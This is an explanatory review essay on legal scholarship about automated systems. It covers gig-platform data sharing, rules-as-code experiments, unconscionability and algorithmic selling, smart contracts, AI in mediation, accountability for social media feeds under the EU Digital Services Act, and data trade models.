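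Findlay and Seah (2020), in *Data Imperialism*, a CAIDG working paper, borrow the term "dual value production" for this. The courier delivers a meal, from which the platform takes a cut, and also supplies data that has its own value. They don't estimate how much platforms earn from such data. This is a real gap, because without an estimate readers can't tell whether workers are missing out on a substantial share of the profits or a few cents a day.

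Findlay and Seah's argument about bargaining does not depend on that figure. A courier who cannot see what others earn, or how the app sets pay, has nothing to base a demand on. They cite research showing that Uber drivers did a great deal of unpaid work to check that the company had paid them correctly. They also mention the delivery company DoorDash, which used customers' tips to cover part of workers' base pay. Workers who do not know that a platform is reusing their data cannot object or ask for a share.

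### Why not labour law or data rights?

Findlay and Seah doubt that labour law alone can fix this. Platforms mostly deny that they employ their workers, so statutes protecting employees may not apply. The workers are scattered and compete for the same short jobs, which makes them hard to organise. Even if a union won them a better rate per delivery, they would still gain nothing from the data.

They are also sceptical about fighting over who owns the data, because people who must accept tracking to get any work cannot meaningfully refuse it. They think it more productive to change where the data goes. They also complain that proposals to give regulators direct access to platforms' data often fail to specify whom the regulation is meant to benefit.

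Data rights have since had some success. Uber drivers used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work, as Turki (2026) notes in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, a German news report. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, to tell drivers more about automated decisions affecting them. But the ruling took years of litigation for a small group of drivers, which tends to support the view that individual rights are not enough.

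### How information looping would work

*Information looping* is Findlay and Seah's term for returning aggregated data to the workers and users who produced it. In the working paper it is part of what they call participatory self-regulation, a version of enforced self-regulation in which workers help to write the rules. The process would run as follows:

1. A state agency requires every platform to hold a licence and makes openness about data a condition of it.
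2. With help from data protection authorities, the agency surveys what personal data each platform automatically produces about workers and customers. It then takes advice on technology for sending information back to them.
3. The platform settles guidelines with its workers on how it will use the data. The agency approves them and can carry out random audits.
4. The platform regularly notifies workers of what is happening to data about them, and releases information about trends only in aggregate, to protect privacy. The agency teaches workers how to use what they receive.
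5. Disputes go to a "negotiation table" for mediation, and the agency can step in.

Suppose couriers learn that average earnings in their district, counting unpaid waiting time, fell by a tenth after an app update, and that the platform sold their route records to a mapping company. They could raise both matters with the platform and cite the figures. They would not need to see the app's code, because the model is designed to avoid audits of algorithms and focus on the decisions they help make.

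It is unclear how much of this is in the published chapter, which Findlay and colleagues list as *Revaluing labour? Secondary data imperialism in platform economies*. The title keeps the theme of data imperialism but drops the working paper's phrase "participatory regulation", though a title is poor evidence of what a chapter contains. Findlay's thinking had moved a little in the meantime. *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms* (Choo and Findlay, 2021) says that organised gig workers do offer a way to assert priorities about data, but that this is not enough without campaigns to tell people how platforms reuse data.

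### Why would a platform share?

Findlay and Seah expect platforms to resist sharing data at first, claiming it as their own and opposing anything that lowers its market value. They would therefore make sharing a condition of the licence a platform needs to operate. Later, they expect platforms to be persuaded to share. They cite John Braithwaite's observation that most firms under enforced self-regulation come to see the benefit of complying voluntarily, and they expect pressure from customers who care about a platform's reputation. They also argue that a market which exploits its workers this heavily will not last.

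The licence is convincing, but the rest is less so. In one of the paper's own examples, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, coordinated their time on the apps to trigger higher "surge" fares. Better information would make such coordination easier, so a platform that shares data may be helping its workers raise its costs. Braithwaite's theory was about corporate crime, where a firm can often comply without strengthening the other side in a pay dispute. Van Doorn and Badger (2020), in *Platform Capitalism's Hidden Abode*, are also less hopeful, seeing the great wealth of the "meta-platforms" that finance these companies as the largest obstacle to workers' power. The model therefore depends more on a determined state agency than the term "self-regulation" suggests, perhaps indefinitely.

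### What lawmakers did instead

Lawmakers have mostly started with labour law, the route Findlay and Seah considered inadequate on its own.

| Measure | Main approach | Information for workers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Platform Workers Act | A legal category between employee and self-employed, with pension contributions, injury compensation and representation | Secondary data is not among its main protections | In force since 1 January 2025 |
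| EU Platform Work Directive | A presumption of employment where a platform controls the work, plus rules on automated management | Explanations of automated systems and a right to take one's work data elsewhere | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) standards | A binding convention with a non-binding recommendation | Draft provisions on automated systems and personal data | Final negotiations scheduled for June 2026; binds only countries that ratify |

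Singapore's Act gives platform workers their own legal status, which answers the objection that they fall outside labour law. It also lets associations represent them in negotiations, which could eventually include data. But a Singaporean courier still has no general right to learn what a platform earns from location records.

The EU directive comes closest to information looping. Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems monitor and which factors those systems use in decisions about them. They must also give workers' representatives average figures for hours and income, much like the aggregates Findlay and Seah wanted. The directive does not provide for a licence or a share in the proceeds from secondary data. But it directly addresses the problem in chapter 3 by forbidding platforms to process personal data of any kind to infer such things as a worker's health, religion or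 union membership.

In June 2025, governments, unions and employers from 187 ILO member states agreed to set binding standards. In *Platform Power and the Future of Work*, Shohbit S credits this decision to years of organising by workers. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so even one adopted on schedule in June 2026 would not bind anyone yet.

The Commission's simplification plan may narrow the GDPR right that Uber's drivers used. It would let organisations refuse access requests that they consider an abuse of the right for purposes other than data protection. They could plausibly refuse a driver who asks for trip records to check a pay calculation. Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the plan would weaken workers' data protection rights, and that the Commission proposed it without fully assessing its effects.

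## Holding automated systems to account: public decisions, contracts, mediation, social media and data trade

A driver who obtains trip records still has to show that the platform broke a rule when it calculated the pay, and then find someone who is accountable for the software. Six of the book's chapters deal with similar problems in other areas, from government decisions to trade agreements. The publisher's page lists these chapters' titles but not their conclusions, and the universities' pages add little. Other research, some of it by the same authors, covers the same problems.

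### Legislation as computer code

Chapter 8, Bateman's *Coding legal norms*, is "an exploratory essay", according to its subtitle. According to ANU College of Law, Bateman's research applies administrative law, the rules on how governments may make decisions, to the algorithms government departments use. Under these rules, officials may do only what a statute allows, and a court can set aside a decision that goes further. When software makes the decision, its programmers have already chosen how to interpret the statute for everyone affected.

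Australia's robodebt scheme shows how badly this can go. The system compared welfare payments with tax records and spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. This did not follow the statute, which clearly based benefits on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, then claimed benefits until June, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and so to owe money. According to *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

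A word such as "reasonable" causes a different problem. Under section 36(1A) of Australia's Copyright Act, a court deciding whether someone authorised another person's infringement must consider whether they took "any reasonable steps" to prevent it. A programmer might write: IF a library puts a warning sign on its photocopier, THEN it has taken reasonable steps. But a library that puts up the sign and then watches a visitor copy an entire novel would pass this test. The programmer can add a condition about supervision, but later cases will depend on other facts. Alternatively, the program could ask a person whether the steps were reasonable, but then a human still has to make the difficult judgement.

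Witt and colleagues tested how far lawyers agree when they write such code. Their programming language represents a statute as true-or-false terms joined by if-then rules. It handles exceptions by letting one rule override another. For example, a rule that copying without permission is infringement gives way to a stronger rule that fair dealing for research is not.

Three legally trained research assistants each spent up to seven and a half hours a week on the task for two weeks in late 2020. In the first week they worked alone on the fair dealing exceptions. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers compared the results before and after tidying names and formatting.

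| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the coders' disagreement in the first week was about style, since tidying alone raised the overlap in their terms from 4% to 40%. But some was about law. One coder used a single term for "research or study", while another used at least eight. The single term may be wrong, because an Australian court has considered research and study separately. The Act also lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders did not encode them as obligations.

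The experiment is too small to show how much a planning meeting helps. The coders worked on different sections each week, and people who have just written a shared list of terms will naturally use the same terms. The rules are more informative, because most of them did not match even after tidying. Even if the coders had agreed, the code could still be wrong, since all three could make the same mistake. Australian courts do not give advance rulings on hypothetical cases, so nobody can get a judge to approve the code before a department uses it.

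Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, describe a famous 1986 project whose researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a program and reported "little difficulty" in resolving ambiguities. They also cite a two-sentence provision that had 48 possible readings because of its syntax alone. Their own attempt to encode a 2019 law on selling financial products was hard, although banks wanted the code for their compliance systems.

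Matthew Waddington, quoted by the research project COHUBICOL, suggests a more modest aim for coding legislation, which he says is "not really about automating legal decisions". That seems wise for anything that depends on a word like "reasonable". A program can calculate dates and payments and flag the points that need judgment, as the coders did with an asterisk. Administrative law can correct mistakes, but usually only after somebody has challenged a decision. This is a serious weakness when one faulty formula produces hundreds of thousands of decisions.

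### An automated seller and a vulnerable buyer

In chapter 9, Thampapillai applies the principle of unconscionability to AI. This doctrine protects people whom a stronger party has exploited. In Australia, the weaker party must have had a special disadvantage, such as illness or poor command of the language, that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests. The stronger party must have known about this disadvantage and exploited it. *Unconscionability*, a textbook chapter from the CAUL OER Collective, explains that the weaker party can then have the contract set aside unless it was "fair, just and reasonable". In the leading case, from 1983, an elderly couple with limited English had guaranteed their son's business debts to a bank that knew much more about his finances than they did.

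An online shop might sell training courses on credit, using a sales model that adjusts prices and messages to maximise purchases. A man in a manic episode visits at four in the morning, clicks rapidly and buys a course. The model has learned that customers who behave this way rarely refuse a second offer, so it shows him five more courses with a countdown clock, and he buys them all. His illness is probably a special disadvantage, and the shop has profited from it. But no employee has heard of him, and the model holds at most a sensitive inference about him, not a record containing the word "mania".

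Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question about whose knowledge counts in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about mistake rather than vulnerability. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. After a fault on Quoine's side cut off market data, B2C2's program sold ether to other customers at about 250 times its market value. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not keep the benefit.

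The algorithms were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from writing the program up to the time of the trades. He had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market data failed. The majority found he had not known that buyers would be trading by mistake, so Quoine lost. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on discovering the trades.

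The majority's approach would work well if the shop's programmer had written a rule to push extra courses at people who seem manic, because the programmer would have known exactly whom the rule targeted. It works badly for a model that found the pattern itself. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* identifies this as a gap that *Quoine* left. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, emphasise that one or both parties chose to rely on the technology. That choice is a good reason to make the shop responsible for what its model does, but it does not show that anyone at the shop knew about the customer's illness.

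Australian courts have set a high standard for what counts as knowledge. In 2013, the High Court rejected a gambler's claim against a casino, holding that it was not enough that the casino could have learned of his condition by asking. In 2022, however, it ruled against a lender whose procedures had helped it avoid learning about a borrower's finances. A shop that suspects what its model has learned and deliberately avoids checking looks more like the lender, though one that honestly doesn't know might escape liability.

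Cheong and Zou, in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, reviewed the doctrine in Australia, England and Singapore and concluded that judges would have to reshape it. They see more promise in statutes. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can find a "system of conduct" unconscionable without identifying a particular victim. In 2024 the High Court applied this provision to a college that had removed checks on how it enrolled students in courses that left them in debt. Another option is the sliding scale in American commercial law, which lets very unfair terms make up for weaker evidence of unfair bargaining.

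The statute fits the case of the online shop much better than the older doctrine does. A regulator could use the shop's sales records to show what the model does to thousands of customers, without having to prove what anyone knew about a particular customer. But somebody first has to notice the pattern, and the man who bought six courses sees only his own screen and may never suspect that other customers got a different offer.

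### Contracts that execute themselves

Wheeler's chapter 10, *The possibilities of IF-THEN-WHEN*, is about smart contracts. These are agreements that a computer carries out automatically, often on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* gives the vending machine as a simple example, because putting money in produces a drink without the parties having to trust each other. The aim is to make breaking the agreement prohibitively expensive, so the parties don't need a court.

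A café might lock $2,000 into a smart contract with a coffee supplier. If a scanner registers the delivery by noon on Friday, the supplier gets the money. Otherwise, the café gets it back. The supplier doesn't have to worry that the café will pay late or go bankrupt first. But if a storm delays the van until two o'clock, the program still refunds the café at noon. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier would phone, and the café would probably accept the coffee and pay. The parties could write in an exception for storms, but they would need to anticipate the problem and agree on a source of weather data. They could also let a person override the program, but then they would have to trust that person.

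In a separate article, *Modelling the contracts of the future*, Wheeler draws on the contract scholar Ian Macneil to explain how the relationships behind contracts evolve. On that view, the phone call is part of how the contract works. *Smart Contracts*, a law review article, argues that smart contracts revive an older, stricter contract law and reject the flexibility that modern courts allow.

That flexibility includes unconscionability. If the man in the manic episode had paid through a smart contract, he might still be entitled to a refund, but the shop would already have his money and he would have to sue to get it back. If the seller had used an anonymous blockchain account, the man might not know whom to sue. Smart contracts therefore change who has to go to court more than they reduce the need for courts.

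Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, argue more generally that law guides people who can still disobey it, whereas code can make disobedience impossible, as when a golf cart's GPS stops it from leaving the path. They doubt that code will replace law and expect a shifting balance between the two. The early history of blockchains supports their view. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained ether worth tens of millions of dollars. The program had run as written, but most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the ledger and return the money.

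### Is mediation ready?

In mediation, a neutral person helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement but cannot impose one. In chapter 11, Alexander asks whether mediation is ready for the AI age. In a later blog post, *Doing it online*, Alexander (2023) doubts that mediators can get the same results online by copying what works in person.

Some mediation services already use AI. *AI and Mediation* (McLaughlin, 2026), a presentation from the Singapore institute where Alexander also works, lists a Singaporean service that has helped parties prepare cases since 2024, a Californian platform with an AI avatar as mediator, and a Canadian settlement tool. Preparation is the easiest part to automate, since a party can check a summary or a chronology against the documents. Software can also handle a dispute that is only about money. Each side enters a secret figure, and the program reports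 a deal if the figures overlap.

Suppose a builder claims $20,000 for a kitchen but would settle for $13,000, and the homeowner would pay $14,000. The program would produce a deal immediately, but it would not reveal that the homeowner mainly wants a leak fixed before a family wedding. That repair might cost the builder $500 and be worth far more to the homeowner. A mediator would have a good chance of learning this in conversation. Garcia Ayala, who interviewed 21 people about mediation tasks and AI, notes that communication and negotiation coaching remain poorly addressed despite heavy spending on technology.

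Confidentiality is the harder problem. Parties tell mediators things in private that they would not tell each other, such as the lowest offer they would accept. Singapore's Mediation Act generally forbids people to disclose to outsiders what someone said in a mediation. A mediator who pastes the builder's $13,000 into a commercial chatbot may break this rule, because the chatbot's provider receives the figure and may keep it. Prince, in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice*, sees a challenge to neutrality as well as to confidentiality. If one side supplies the software, the other has reason to doubt that it is neutral.

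Predictions can also affect trust. According to CEDR, a British mediation organisation, some law firms use their own AI tools to estimate who would win in court, and mediators now meet parties who quote the result. The other side usually cannot examine how the tool reached its figure. Both sides could use one tool together, but few do, for strategic reasons. *The Role of AI in Mediation* (South, 2025) reports that mediators are divided about AI. South's organisation considers none of their concerns insurmountable, but it sells mediation services and has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

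Replacing the mediator altogether also faces a legal obstacle. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a UN treaty in force since 2020, makes it easier to enforce international commercial settlements in other countries. It defines mediation as a process in which a "third person" assists the parties. It is doubtful that an AI avatar counts as a person in this sense, so a company that settles through one may find the agreement harder to enforce abroad. Mediation looks ready for AI as an assistant, provided the parties know where their information goes.

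### Who answers for a social media feed

Ryan's (2022) *The accountability of algorithms on social media platforms* addresses the software that ranks, recommends and removes posts. ANU's repository has embargoed the chapter until the end of 2099 and displays the whole book's blurb as its abstract, so readers need the book to learn how she treats accountability.

Lechterman (2021) finds in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that writers on AI use "accountability" in widely varying senses. In the sense most useful for regulation, a person or company is accountable when they must explain their conduct to somebody who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The company that runs an algorithm can be accountable in this sense, though the algorithm itself cannot. Council of Europe experts treat transparency as a precondition for accountability, because people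 cannot judge conduct that is hidden from them.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains the most developed set of duties in force in 2026. Kandov examines its rules on filtering and recommendation in *Regulatory Approaches for Algorithms on Online Platforms in the Digital Services Act*. The Act's strictest duties fall on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

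| Duty | Platforms | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main factors behind recommendations | All but small firms | Users |
| Give reasons for removing or demoting a post | All | The user who posted it |
| Offer a feed that does not rely on profiling | Very large | Users |
| Assess and reduce risks to society, with a yearly independent audit | Very large | Auditors and the European Commission |
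| Give approved researchers access to data | Very large | Researchers |

The Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover, the kind of credible consequence that Ford found missing from ethics codes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first such penalty under the Act. The decision concerned misleading blue check marks, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and did not settle whether X's ranking of posts had harmed anyone.

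The gap matters to users. A teenager who watches a few videos about dieting may then get hundreds about extreme weight loss. She can read about the main factors behind her feed and turn off profiling. If the platform removed a video she had made, she could demand reasons and complain, but the Act gives her no similar right to reasons for each video the platform shows her. She could claim compensation if she proved that the platform had breached the Act and that the breach had harmed her, but the company would hold most of the evidence. *Seeing what others are seeing*, a dissertation on these transparency rules, examines whom the new forms of accountability include and exclude. The Act gives regulators, auditors and researchers much more to work with than it gives her.

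### Data across borders

National rules like these are harder to enforce when the data is in another country. Trade agreements increasingly limit what governments may do about that, for example by banning requirements to store data within the country (data localisation). *Models and data trade regulation and the road to an agreement* (Gao, 2022) covers this in chapter 15. SMU's library record gives no abstract for the chapter, but Gao sets out three models in a paper for the Hinrich Foundation. He argues that the United States champions the sovereignty of the firm, China that of the state and the EU that of the individual.

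The American, European and Chinese models would treat a fitness app that stores its European users' heart rates in Texas differently. Under the American model, the company should be free to choose the cheapest or best server. The European model would allow the transfer if the users' privacy rights remain protected. A Chinese regulator would ask whether the data could harm national security, and might insist on keeping it in China. In *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics*, Gao attributes the American position partly to the needs of internet companies, most of which depend on moving data freely.

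Gao would build an agreement from whatever the United States and China already accept. He told Singapore Management University (2021) that China might accept free data flows and a ban on localisation requirements if a deal adequately addressed its security concerns. SMU City Perspectives' *Why can't nations agree on data sovereignty in the digital age?* likewise reports an expectation that countries will move towards a more united model as they come to understand each other's models.

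Some convergence has happened since, though partly in the opposite direction. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on free data flows and localisation in the World Trade Organization's e-commerce talks. In 2025 it began restricting bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China on national security grounds. China relaxed some of its controls on data exports in 2024. The label "sovereignty of the firm" now fits American policy less well than it did when Gao devised it.

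The WTO talks produced a text in July 2024, five and a half years after negotiations began. Its provisions include electronic signatures, online consumer protection and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The United States did not endorse it. About 70 members asked to add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook. This requires consensus among all members, and India was among those that objected in December 2024. The text resembles the first step of Gao's route because it is limited to what most of the negotiators could accept. It therefore contains no general guarantee of free data flows and no ban on localisation, the two issues on which his three models differ most.
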